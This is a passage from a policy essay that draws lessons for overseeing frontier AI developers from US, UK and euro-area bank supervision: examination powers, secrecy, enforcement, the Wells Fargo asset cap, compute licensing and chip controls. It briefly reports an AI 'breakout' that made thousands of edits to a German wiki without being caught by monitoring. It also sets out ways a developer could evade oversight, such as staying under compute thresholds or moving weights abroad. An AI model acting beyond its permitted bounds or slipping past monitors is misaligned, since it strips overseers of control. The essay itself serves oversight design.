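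Even if the overseer obtained the logs, they might not be enough to establish wrongdoing. Companies often lobby politicians legally, and an executive could have a good reason to ask a model about one politician's weaknesses. An examiner would have to judge what the executive was trying to do. Theft from a bank is often easier to establish, because money is missing from one account and has turned up in another.

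Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers should record who made each important decision and who objected beforehand. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished. This could help with reckless decisions that a worried employee wants someone outside to know about. It would do little if executives kept a decision out of the record.

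### What outsiders can see for themselves

Some evidence comes from outside the developer, most obviously electricity use. A typical AI chip from 2024 might manage 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so 30,000 of them would take about 96 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the ARI blueprint. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs 42 megawatts for over three months. That is roughly as much as 130,000 British homes use, and an electricity company would certainly notice it.

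The electricity company wouldn't know what the power was for, because a data centre that answers customers' questions can use as much as one that trains a new model. Electricity records are also nearly useless for catching insiders. If executives set aside 1,000 chips for a private project, probably enough to run thousands of copies of a model at once, those chips would draw 1.4 megawatts. At a company using 1,000 megawatts, that is 0.14% of the total, far too little to stand out from normal daily variation.

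An overseer can use chip sales to estimate roughly how much a developer could do. Few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and they know whom they sell to. Their records don't cover chips that a buyer later resells or smuggles abroad, and they contain little about developers that rent chips, because the buyer is the cloud company. Financial reporting can fill part of this gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But much of that money is for chips the company will use years from now, and an overseer can't tell from a contract what anyone will do with them.

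Cloud companies know more because they can see which customer is using which chips, for how long, and often how much data moves between them. Thousands of chips working closely together for months probably means a training run. But the cloud company usually can't see what the model is learning or what a customer's staff are asking it to do, and a developer with its own data centres leaves no such records with anyone else. Some cloud companies also have a conflict of interest. Google rents out computing power and builds frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Public ownership of compute would deal with that conflict, but a public owner still wouldn't automatically know what its tenants were doing.

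Finally, an overseer could act on the traces that models leave on other people's systems. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes how two outside researchers found 15,000 edits to a German wiki by searching the open web. OpenAI had known about the incident, which took place in May, but hadn't disclosed it. Finding those edits wouldn't have required a company report or special access, and an overseer with a few good researchers could do the same sort of work tomorrow. But it would find only what had reached the open web, so it would miss an executive's private project that stayed on the company's own machines.

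## How do bank examiners see inside a bank, and which laws let them?

An *examination* is an inspection of a firm's records, systems and staff under a standing legal right. Bank examiners work mostly from records that never leave the bank. Outsiders studying an AI developer usually can't get this kind of evidence.

A large US bank usually has several supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which Congress created during the Civil War, supervises national banks. These banks hold a federal *charter*, the legal permission a firm needs to operate as a bank. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding company, the parent that owns the bank and often other financial businesses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures customers' deposits and can examine any bank it insures.

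### A year at a large bank

In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2015) explain what bank supervisors do, but don't judge how well supervision works. They were economists at the New York Fed who interviewed its supervisors in 2014 and used its internal records of staff hours. The basic routine they describe survives, although US agencies have cut back parts of it since 2025.

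At the start of the year, the team assigned to a bank makes a plan that lists the bank's biggest risks, identifies which ones to study closely and leaves some time for surprises. Senior Fed officials set the final priorities. The bank doesn't see the plan, so its managers can't tidy up only the departments that examiners will visit.

Most of the work is reading and talking. The bank sends in daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, some on standard forms that let supervisors compare banks. The team can also ask for any of the bank's internal reports. It reads reports to directors with particular care, because they show what the directors knew when they made a decision. The team receives far more material than it can read closely, so examiners look mainly for changes. If credit card losses have doubled since the last report, for example, they ask why.

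The team's senior officer meets the chief executive and the board, while its specialists meet the finance chief, the heads of the main businesses and the internal auditors. Supervisors often ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. They also ask open questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A manager who can't answer may not have thought about the risk, even if the paperwork is in order.

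When something looks worrying, the team can open a targeted examination. Suppose it thinks the bank is lending too freely on office buildings. It sends the bank a letter announcing the examination and asking for documents, and writes a memo listing the questions it wants to answer. Examiners might then pull a sample of loan files and check whether each loan followed the bank's own policy. The files let them test the bank's summary of its lending against the records behind it. The examiners write up their conclusions, present them to managers at a closing meeting and send a formal report.

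Supervisors also carry out *horizontal reviews*, which examine one issue at several banks. One long-running programme looks at large loans that several banks have made together. In 2015 it covered loans of at least $20 million shared by three or more supervised institutions. Supervisors can see whether one bank treats a shared loan as sound while another regards it as doubtful, which examiners at a single bank couldn't do.

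Stress tests check whether banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed devises a hypothetical one, with perhaps 10% unemployment and a crash in house prices, and estimates each bank's losses from detailed data the bank has supplied. Suppose the recession would reduce a bank's capital ratio from 12% to 8.5%. Under a system it adopted in 2020, the Fed adds that fall of 3.5 percentage points to a basic minimum of 4.5%, so the bank has to hold capital of roughly 8%, plus a surcharge if it is one of the very largest. The test depends on honest data, but the bank can't pass by making optimistic assumptions, because the Fed chooses the recession and calculates the losses itself.

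At the end of the cycle, the team uses its evidence to rate the bank. Large firms now get separate grades for capital, liquidity (whether they can find cash when they need it), and governance and controls. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, banks in satisfactory condition generally get a new rating every 12 to 18 months.

Supervisors send a bank private written findings during the year, without waiting for its rating. The most common is a *matter requiring attention* (MRA), which describes a weakness that the bank must fix in a reasonable time. A more urgent version requires immediate attention. Between January 2011 and November 2014, supervisors issued about 1,340 MRAs and 160 of the urgent kind to the most complex firms that the New York Fed oversaw, and took about 20 formal actions, such as public orders. The MRAs that the firms had resolved by the end of 2014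 had taken an average of 1.4 years.

### How many examiners, and where do they sit?

The New York Fed's supervision group had about 675 staff at the end of 2014, about 75 fewer than at its peak in 2011. A dedicated team of 9 to 21 people, 13 on average, supervised each of the most complex firms. An average of nine specialists in particular risks also worked on each firm.

These teams are small compared with the banks they supervise. JPMorgan Chase had about 240,000 employees in 2014. Even with both the largest team and the most specialists, it would have had only about 39 Fed supervisors, or one for every 6,000 employees. The OCC also had examiners there, but no team of this size can check a bank's work item by item. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that the bank remains responsible for finding and managing its risks, while supervisors check that it has good ways of doing so. This kind of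 supervision works best when the bank's own auditors and risk managers are competent and honest. It is weaker against misuse by people at the top, who may control what those auditors and risk managers see.

Newer figures are less complete. The OCC's *Examinations* page reports more than 2,000 examiners nationwide. Tarullo cites 2025 press reports that the Fed would cut its supervision staff by 30% and that the OCC was also cutting jobs.

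The OCC has traditionally stationed examiners full-time at the largest national banks. The New York Fed used to do much the same, and for about ten years its teams spent around 90% of their hours on site. By 2014 the figure had fallen to about 55%, and the Fed was moving the teams permanently to its own offices. By then examiners could reach the banks' systems remotely, and managers hoped that seating the teams together would help examiners share information and stay independent. British supervisors already worked mostly from their own offices and visited banks for meetings and reviews.

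A resident examiner can pick up things that nobody writes down, such as a risk manager no longer being invited to important meetings. But somebody who spends every day at a bank may start to see things as its staff do. The Fed deals with this partly by moving examiners between banks at least every five years, with occasional extensions. Senior officers in New York had stayed an average of only 2.3 years. Such short stays protect their independence but leave them little time to understand one of the most complicated companies in the world.

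Continuous access seems more important than physical presence. An examiner who can log in to the bank's systems from across town would learn more than one who has a desk in the building but no right to open the files.

### The laws that open the files

Bank examiners have a very broad legal right to look inside a bank. Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, empowers examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers and agents under oath. The provision dates from 1864. It required two examinations a year until 1980, but the Comptroller now decides how often examiners come. In 1933 Congress extended it to a bank's *affiliates*, companies connected to it by ownership. An examiner can therefore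 follow a suspicious deal into a sister company, and the bank could lose its charter if that company refuses to cooperate.

Section 1820 of the U.S. Code, *Administration of Corporation*, gives FDIC examiners a similar power of "thorough examination" and requires them to make "a full and detailed report". It also lets the banking agencies take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas in connection with an examination. Banks must generally have a full on-site examination every 12 months, but well-run banks with less than $3 billion in assets can go 18 months. Most US banks are below that size.

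Under section 1844(c), part of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, the Fed may demand "reports under oath" about a holding company's finances and its systems for controlling risk, and may examine the company and its subsidiaries. *Examination Strategy and Risk-Focused Examinations* (2008), a chapter of the Fed's manual for examiners, interprets the Fed's authority over the banks it supervises as covering "all books and records".

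Banks also buy many services from other companies, including data processing and cloud computing. Under Section 1867(c), examiners can review a contractor's work "to the same extent as if" the bank were doing it on its own premises (U.S. Code, 2010), so a bank can't put its records beyond their reach by hiring a contractor. This would be a useful precedent for AI, since a cloud company may own the machines a developer uses to train and run its models.

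Two further laws make it easier for examiners to get honest answers. A company's communications with its lawyers are normally *privileged*, meaning that opponents in a lawsuit can't demand them, but showing them to an outsider can destroy that protection. Under section 1828(x), giving information to a supervisor "shall not be construed as waiving" the privilege with respect to anyone else. A bank can therefore show an examiner its lawyers' memo about a failed control and still withhold it from customers who sue. Banks and their regulators have long disagreed about whether an examiner can insist on seeing privileged papers, but the provision removes one of the best reasons for refusing.

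The other law is section 1517 of title 18, the federal criminal code. Anyone who "corruptly obstructs or attempts to obstruct" an agency's examination of a financial institution, such as a manager who shreds files to mislead an examiner, faces up to five years in prison.

### How an examination differs from a search or subpoena

Examiners need no judge's approval and no suspected offence to carry out an ordinary bank examination, and they can come back a month later to ask about something else. American police generally need a warrant to search an office, and a judge grants one only if there is good reason to think that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. A subpoena orders someone to hand over documents or give evidence, usually for a particular investigation or lawsuit, and the recipient can ask a court to narrow or cancel it.

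The US Supreme Court had to separate these powers in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). In 2005 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, asked several national banks for unpublished data about their mortgage lending, "in lieu of" a subpoena. He wanted to know whether they had discriminated against minority borrowers. The OCC and an association of banks sued to stop him under section 484, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on visitorial powers*, which restricts who may exercise such powers over a national bank. "Visitorial powers" is an old term for a government's right to inspect and oversee a corporation. Federal law gives most of that right over national banks to the OCC, with exceptions for Congress and the courts.

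Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that overseeing a corporation and enforcing the law are different powers. New York could sue a national bank for breaking a valid state law and collect evidence through the court, but its attorney general couldn't demand the bank's records on his own authority, as a supervisor could. Scalia trusted judges to prevent "undirected rummaging" through a bank's books during a lawsuit.

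Much of a bank examiner's job can fairly be described as undirected rummaging. Examiners read loan files to find out whether anything is wrong, without needing to suspect a problem first. An AI overseer with only a prosecutor's powers would have to suspect a developer before it could look, and when a developer deploys AI internally, people outside the company may have no reason to suspect anything.

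### Why the correspondence is secret

*Confidential supervisory information* is information that a bank and its supervisor exchange in an examination and that the law keeps from the public. It includes the bank's rating and nearly all the findings. The New York Fed's figures for 2011 to 2014 include roughly 1,540 actions, of which only the formal ones, about 20, were generally public. The information belongs to the supervisor, so a bank can't publish its rating, even a good one, and a journalist can't get it on request.

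The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) justifies secrecy on the usual ground that effective supervision depends on a candid exchange of information. If anything a bank told its examiner could become public, its managers would say as little as possible and have a lawyer check every word. Secrecy also helps prevent bank runs. If supervisors announced that a bank had weak controls, depositors might withdraw their money immediately, and the bank might fail because of a problem it could have fixed in six months.

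Only part of this argument carries over to AI. Customers don't keep their savings with an AI developer, so bad publicity wouldn't cause anything like a bank run. The argument about candour does carry over, and there is a much stronger argument about security, because a public report on how a developer guards its weights would greatly help anyone trying to steal them.

Secrecy means that hardly anyone can check the supervisors. If the public can't see a bank's rating, it can't tell whether supervisors noticed a problem years ago and were too gentle about it. Section 481 does let the Comptroller publish a national bank's examination report if the bank hasn't acted on his recommendations to his satisfaction within 120 days, but he must first give the bank 90 days' notice.

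The FDIC and OCC have proposed loosening the rules on sharing confidential supervisory information. A national bank generally needs the OCC's approval before it shares this information with outsiders. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that the proposals would generally let banks share it with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners without asking each time. The OCC would also release some older material. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* notes that the restrictions would not cover documents a bank creates for its own business and not in response to the OCC.

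Secrecy also depends on the security of the supervisors' own computers. The OCC had to tell Congress about a cyber incident in which someone gained unauthorised access to highly sensitive information, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). In July 2026 the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC announced extra precautions. A bank's managers point out the material they consider most sensitive, such as network diagrams and the detailed results of tests in which hired hackers try to break in, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026). Examiners may then read it at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. In an FDIC press release (2026), the agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the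 law prevents them.

Reading documents on site is a sensible compromise, and it would suit an AI overseer, which has little reason to keep a copy of a developer's weights. But the supervisor then depends more on the firm's systems, and an examiner who takes no copy may find it harder to prove later what a document contained.

### Britain and the euro area

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, either can send a firm a written notice demanding information or documents that are "reasonably required" for its work. The Act doesn't let them demand legally privileged material.

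Section 166 lets regulators bring in a *skilled person*, usually from an accountancy, law or consulting firm, to investigate and report on a particular problem. The regulator can have the bank hire an expert it approves of, or since 2013 it can appoint one directly. The bank pays in both cases. So if the PRA doubts a bank's capital calculations but has no one free to check them, it can have a specialist spend several months on them. This power would be attractive to an AI overseer, which is likely to be short of experts. But a consulting firm may hope to win other work from the bank it is investigating, and the few people who could review a frontier AI model may have even closer ties to the developers.

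PRA and FCA rules also require British firms to be open and cooperative and to volunteer anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. In 2013 the FCA's predecessor fined Prudential, an insurer, £30 million for not disclosing its plan to buy a huge Asian rival. The regulator learned of the plan after it leaked to the media. This kind of duty is valuable because supervisors can't ask about something they have never heard of, such as an AI model that a company has kept secret and uses only internally.

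In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises more than a hundred of the largest banks, using teams drawn from its own staff and national authorities. Its powers come from the Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation of 2013. Article 10 lets it demand information from banks, their staff and the companies to which they outsource work. Article 11 lets its investigators examine and copy books and records, and ask for explanations in writing or in person. Article 12 allows it to inspect business premises, without warning if necessary.

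Some countries require a judge's permission for an inspection, especially if the bank resists and the authorities need help from the police. Under Article 13, the judge can check that the ECB's decision is genuine and that the proposed measures aren't arbitrary or excessive, but can't decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the ECB's file on the bank. Only the EU's courts can review whether the decision is lawful.

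### What US agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress has left the main examination statutes in place, but the agencies have changed how they use them. The Fed sent new operating principles to its supervisors in October 2025 and expanded them in April 2026. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, tell staff to concentrate on material financial risks rather than processes and paperwork that pose no such risk. To issue a finding about a bank's safety and soundness, supervisors must now show that a weakness has already done significant harm to the bank's finances or creates "a significant probability of significant harm". They can still mention smaller problems, but only as observations that the bank is free to ignore.

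Horizontal reviews of large banks now go ahead only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. Supervisors must also rely as far as possible on other agencies' examinations. If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it, supervisors will normally record an observation instead of an MRA. This gives banks a good reason to look for their own mistakes, but it also lets a bank avoid a formal finding by disclosing a weakness just before an examination.

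The OCC and the FDIC went further and wrote a similar standard into a binding rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or that could reasonably be expected to harm them or cause a loss to the deposit insurance fund. According to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), the Fed didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

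The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal, which they summarise in the Federal Register (2026). One supporter complained that bank employees were spending more and more time complying with examiners' demands, and another that officials were making policy privately, one bank at a time, instead of writing public rules. Opponents replied that poor policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that examiners would now have to wait too long. The agencies answered that this didn't match their experience, but offered little evidence. The opponents' point seems at least plausible, since a bank that doesn't record who approved its loans may not discover for years that the loans are bad.

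Other changes are smaller. For banks with less than $30 billion in assets, the OCC dropped every examination requirement that came only from its own policy, effective January 2026, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. In April the agencies barred regulators from using *reputation risk*, the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank, according to the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026). In January the Fed also relaxed its definition of a "well managed" large bank, and more banks immediately qualified.

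Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, denies that any of this weakens supervision. In a Federal Reserve press release (2025), she described the aim as sharpening the Fed's focus, not narrowing it. She has a point, because a bank with dozens of open findings may spend as much effort on the trivial ones as on the one that could ruin it. But the formal standard for a finding is narrower than it was.

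The number of findings has also fallen sharply. In late 2014 the dozen most complex firms under the New York Fed had about 710 open MRAs and urgent findings, or nearly 60 each. At the end of 2025 the eight US banking groups that pose the greatest risk to the financial system had 121, or about 15 each, according to the Federal Reserve. The two groups are different, and banks may well have become safer in between, so the figures can't show how much of the fall came from better banks and how much from less demanding supervisors. In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing the remaining findings, and it has closed or downgraded some that didn't meet the new standard.

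An AI overseer that adopted this standard would miss most of what it was set up to find. A bank that takes foolish risks will usually lose money eventually, so harm to its finances is a reasonable test of whether a weakness matters. But an AI developer whose executives used a model to spy on their critics might lose nothing, and might even become more profitable. Its overseer would need a standard based on harm to other people.

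The Fed has also changed how it checks that a bank has fixed a problem. In 2015, according to Eisenbach and colleagues, a key question was whether the fix would last. Supervisors are now expected to close a finding promptly, without testing whether the fix lasts. If the bank's internal audit is effective and has approved the work, they normally don't repeat its checks. This avoids duplicated work at a bank with good auditors. Copying this approach for AI would be risky, because a company's own check can miss things, as Anthropic's first search of its transcripts did.

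## Why do banks obey their supervisors, and what would make an AI developer obey?

A matter requiring attention (MRA) is a letter from supervisors that carries no fine. Banks still tend to fix the problems it describes, because supervisors can take much stronger measures against banks that don't. Most of these measures are in section 1818 of title 12 of the U.S. Code.

### From a letter to closure

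| Measure | Who decides | How the bank or officer can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Private finding | Examiners and their managers | Appeal inside the agency |
| Written agreement | The supervisor and the bank together | Refuse to sign, and risk formal charges |
| Cease-and-desist order | The supervisor, after a hearing or with the bank's consent | Go to a federal appeals court within 30 days, unless the bank consented |
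| Temporary order | The supervisor, with immediate effect | Go to a federal district court within ten days |
| Money penalty | The supervisor, by written notice | Ask for a hearing within 20 days, then go to an appeals court |
| Removal of an officer | The supervisor, after a hearing or with the officer's consent | Go to an appeals court within 30 days, unless the officer consented |
| Loss of deposit insurance | The FDIC's board, which can't delegate the decision | Contest it at a hearing, then go to an appeals court |

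Suppose examiners find that a bank lends without checking whether borrowers can repay. They issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), and when nothing has changed a year later, they lower the bank's rating for management. If the bank still does nothing, the law lets the agency treat the poor rating as an unsafe or unsound practice, which is a ground for a formal order. A bank that ignores private findings can therefore face legal consequences, even though no court enforces the findings themselves.

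The supervisor may first offer a written agreement, in which the bank promises to fix specific problems. The agency normally publishes the agreement and can penalize the bank for breaking it. A cease-and-desist order is stronger because the agency can impose it without the bank's consent. The order can require the bank not only to end a practice but also to repay customers, sell a loan, hire qualified managers or stop growing.

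A bank that contests the charges gets a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days after the agency files them. The agency then decides the case it brought, and its order stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. An AI overseer would need a similar rule, since a developer might otherwise keep using a model for another year or more while it appealed.

Temporary orders bind a bank as soon as it receives them. An agency can issue one when waiting for a hearing would endanger the bank or its depositors, or when the bank's records are too poor to show its financial condition. A similar power to act on bad records would be useful in overseeing AI, because an overseer that finds gaps in a developer's logs may not be able to prove anything else.

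A bank can owe up to $12,567 for each day it breaks a law, a final order or a written agreement, according to the OCC's *Notification of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025). The maximum rises to $62,829 a day for more serious conduct, such as reckless practices that form part of a pattern. For a knowing violation that causes the bank a substantial loss or brings the wrongdoer a substantial gain, it is $2,513,215 a day, or 1% of the bank's assets if that is less. The 2025 figures still apply because the White House budget office cancelled this year's increase (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026). A full year at the top rate is about $917 million, which would ruin most banks, although the largest American bank earns roughly that much in a week.

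Supervisors can also act against individuals. To remove an officer, the agency has to show three things: misconduct, harm to the bank or its depositors (or personal gain to the officer), and either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A removed officer is generally banned from every insured bank in the country. Officers can't avoid a ban by resigning first, because the agency still has six years to bring the case. The threat of a ban may well frighten a chief executive more than a fine that the shareholders will pay.

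A bank that loses its deposit insurance has to tell every depositor. Existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years, but new ones aren't insured, so few people would leave their money there for long. If the bank has a national charter, the Comptroller must also appoint the FDIC as *receiver*, to wind up or sell it.

### The Wells Fargo asset cap

In September 2016 three authorities fined Wells Fargo a total of $185 million for opening about 1.5 million accounts without customers' permission, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*. After more scandals, the Fed issued a cease-and-desist order in February 2018 that barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion according to Schroeder and Anand's *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (2025). The Federal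 Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank could still take deposits and make loans. The bank consented to the order, which every director had to sign, and agreed to replace four directors within the year.

Wells Fargo's executives thought they could satisfy the Fed in about a year, but it took more than seven. In *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, Levitt estimates the lost profits at about $36 billion, almost 200 times the 2016 fines. The estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as its main competitors, which is doubtful for a bank in the middle of a scandal. But even a quarter of that figure would be almost 50 times the fines.

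The bank hired thousands of people to improve its controls, and they spent years looking for gaps in its procedures. At one branch, a manager had found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a closet. They had piled up because the bank had no adequate system for making sure staff processed them. Other banks noticed the punishment. When Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer in October 2024 about whether her bank was under a secret asset cap, its shares fell 5% before she could deny it.

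The cap also hurt people outside the bank. When the US government launched emergency loans for small businesses in 2020, Wells Fargo expected to reach its limit after lending $10 billion. The Fed agreed to relax the cap for these loans, but the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, and by then Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of it.

The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had assessed the bank's changes (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats, critics in Congress called the Fed's vote a "rubber stamp" and asked the Fed to break up the bank, citing continued misconduct. They may be right that the cap didn't make Wells Fargo trustworthy, but it clearly got more of the executives' attention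 than the fines had.

It was also easy to check, because a bank's total assets appear in its accounts. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a cap on compute, which would probably hold the company back less. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year, so a developer with no new chips could still train much better models.

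### What a bank can't do without

Wells Fargo could have refused to consent and fought the Fed in court, but it needed the state's permission and support to keep operating as a bank.

Besides its charter, a bank depends on deposit insurance, which covers each depositor up to $250,000 if the bank fails, so customers don't have to study its finances before depositing their savings. A bank that lost its insurance would have to attract savers while nearly all its competitors offered a government guarantee. A bank also makes payments through its account at the central bank, which may lend to it when too many depositors want their money at once. A small bank can pay a larger one to handle its payments, but the larger bank has a supervisor too.

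An AI developer can train a model, use it internally and sell it without any of this. It needs chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, and gets most of them from private companies and investors. Governments control some things it wants, such as building permits and work visas, but officials grant those for other reasons. If they tried to withdraw a building permit because they disliked a company's safety tests, a court might well stop them.

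If a statute let an overseer issue orders to AI developers, a court could enforce the orders, and most companies obey most laws without a fight. But developers would hold no valuable permission that the overseer could withdraw, so it would depend on fines and lawsuits for anything serious.

Even the threat to revoke a bank's charter is weak if nobody believes the supervisor will do it. Closing one of the largest banks could start a financial crisis. That is partly why the asset cap was so useful, because it hurt Wells Fargo badly without cutting off its customers. An AI overseer would face a similar problem if hospitals and government departments came to rely on one company's models. It would need measures between a fine and a shutdown, such as a ban on training larger models.

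### When concealment pays

Suppose a developer learns that its new model is dangerous and has to decide whether to tell the overseer. Let G be what the developer gains by hiding the problem, p the chance that the overseer finds out, and F the penalty if it does. The expected penalty is p × F, so a developer that cares only about money will hide the problem if G > p × F.

Suppose that reporting a problem would delay a release and cost the company $2 billion. The penalty for hiding it is $1 million, the maximum for a single violation under California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Even if the overseer is certain to find out, the company comes out $1.999 billion ahead by hiding the problem. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't change this, because detection is already certain. If the chance of detection were 10%, which may be too high an estimate for internal deployment, only a fine above $20 billion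 would deter the company. Banking law is a stronger deterrent because its fines grow daily, but even two years at the top rate comes to only about $1.8 billion.

Now suppose the company needs an operating licence worth $100 billion in future profits. If the overseer always withdrew the licence after discovering concealment, a 10% chance of detection would mean an expected loss of about $10 billion, five times the gain from concealment. Concealment would become unprofitable once the chance of detection rose above about 2%.

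The overseer might, however, hesitate to withdraw the licence. Let L be the value of the licence and q the chance that the overseer withdraws it after finding out. The company now hides the problem if G > p × (F + q × L). With a 10% chance of detection, the company must believe that q is at least about 20% to be deterred. Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from research on regulation, which suggests that a warning has little force if the recipient knows that an order will never follow.

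This calculation leaves out a lot. Many companies are honest on principle, and some fear that an employee will go to the press. But a developer that expects to go bankrupt has less to lose by cheating, because its licence is worth little to it. Executives may also want something other than money. A lifetime ban from the industry might restrain someone who was using a model to settle a personal score, but it would do little to deter someone who expected to control the government.

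### What could take the place of a charter?

Wills's proposed ban on large training runs by unsupervised developers comes closest, because the right to train would work much like a charter. *Frontier AI Regulation* raised the possibility of licensing in 2023. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three kinds of licence for developing and deploying models, including one for any training run above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the ARI blueprint. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that licensing would be lawful in the United States even if the constitutional right to free speech protects language models, because developers would have enough procedural safeguards, though judges might disagree.

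An overseer that could withdraw a developer's licence could demand almost anything that a bank supervisor can, including access to files and better security. The simplest way for a developer to avoid this would be to stay just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how much room there is for argument about which compute counts, such as that used to generate training data or to repeat part of a failed run. They also point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. They suggest covering companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, which would be harder to avoid.

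Another gap in a training licence is that a developer that loses it keeps the weights of its existing models and could go on using the best one internally for years. A bank that loses its deposit insurance, by contrast, soon loses its deposits. To close this gap, the licence would have to cover running powerful models as well as training them.

Control over the supply of chips could make refusal much harder. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let developers build up huge quantities of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, so a government could enforce the rule through a few suppliers. But the rule wouldn't affect chips a developer already has, and a company that expected trouble could stockpile chips.

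*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would deal with stockpiling. They could take part in a very large training run only with a digital licence, which would expire after a set time. An authority could stop a developer's future runs by not renewing the licence. If the chips needed a licence for any use, the authority could shut them down remotely.

This would bring an overseer fairly close to a central bank's position, because nobody at the company would have to carry out the decision. But older chips would lack the feature, and a skilled developer might find a way to disable it. Belfield also acknowledges that his plan makes much less sense if better algorithms greatly reduce the compute that frontier training needs.

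Governments could set conditions for AI developers through purchasing without first creating a new regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues want public bodies to buy only from developers that can say who has the power to stop a system and who outside the company checks its decisions. A contract could also give the buyer a right to inspect. But a developer can refuse the contract, and executives with something serious to hide would gladly do so if government work brought in 3% of the company's revenue. A defence ministry that depended on a model might also be reluctant to cancel its contract.

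Protection from lawsuits could give developers a benefit closer to deposit insurance. Under Ball's proposal, government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that met a higher standard of care, and the law would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection matters only as much as developers fear being sued, so a company that felt safe in court would stay out. A company that joined could look for the most lenient certifier, although Ball includes safeguards against this. The threat of losing the protection also wouldn't much worry executives who wanted to misuse their own company's models, because the protection has little to do with that kind of misuse.

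The law could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect a developer's security, and if it refused cover, the developer would have to close or change its practices. But insurers struggle to price disasters that have never happened, and they pay only up to a limit. Secret misuse inside a company would also produce few claims, because the victims might never find out who harmed them.

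A licence backed by control over chips might stop a developer determined to refuse oversight. Purchasing and liability could support a licence, but neither would stop such a developer.

### Could a developer move abroad?

Strict conditions would give a developer a reason to leave the country, but an AI overseer could still stop it from selling its models there. US bank supervisors have a similar power over foreign banks. If an executive of a foreign bank ignores a case against him under section 1818 and the bank doesn't remove him, the FDIC can end deposit insurance at the bank's US branches for that reason alone. Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* is optimistic about how far domestic law can shape what companies do elsewhere, though it expects governments will also need to regulate some foreign developers directly.

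Closing the market does nothing against a company that trains a model abroad and keeps it for its own use. Belfield proposes barring countries without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Mehta would also link oversight to export controls. A developer could still easily move its headquarters to an uncertified country, but would struggle to train its next model there. These import limits would need the agreement of the few countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines, and would give excluded countries a stronger reason to make their own.

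Chip controls would do less to stop a developer from leaving with a model it had already trained. The developer could copy the weights to another country in hours and run them there on far fewer chips than training required. An overseer would have to learn of the plan and act before the copy left.

### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

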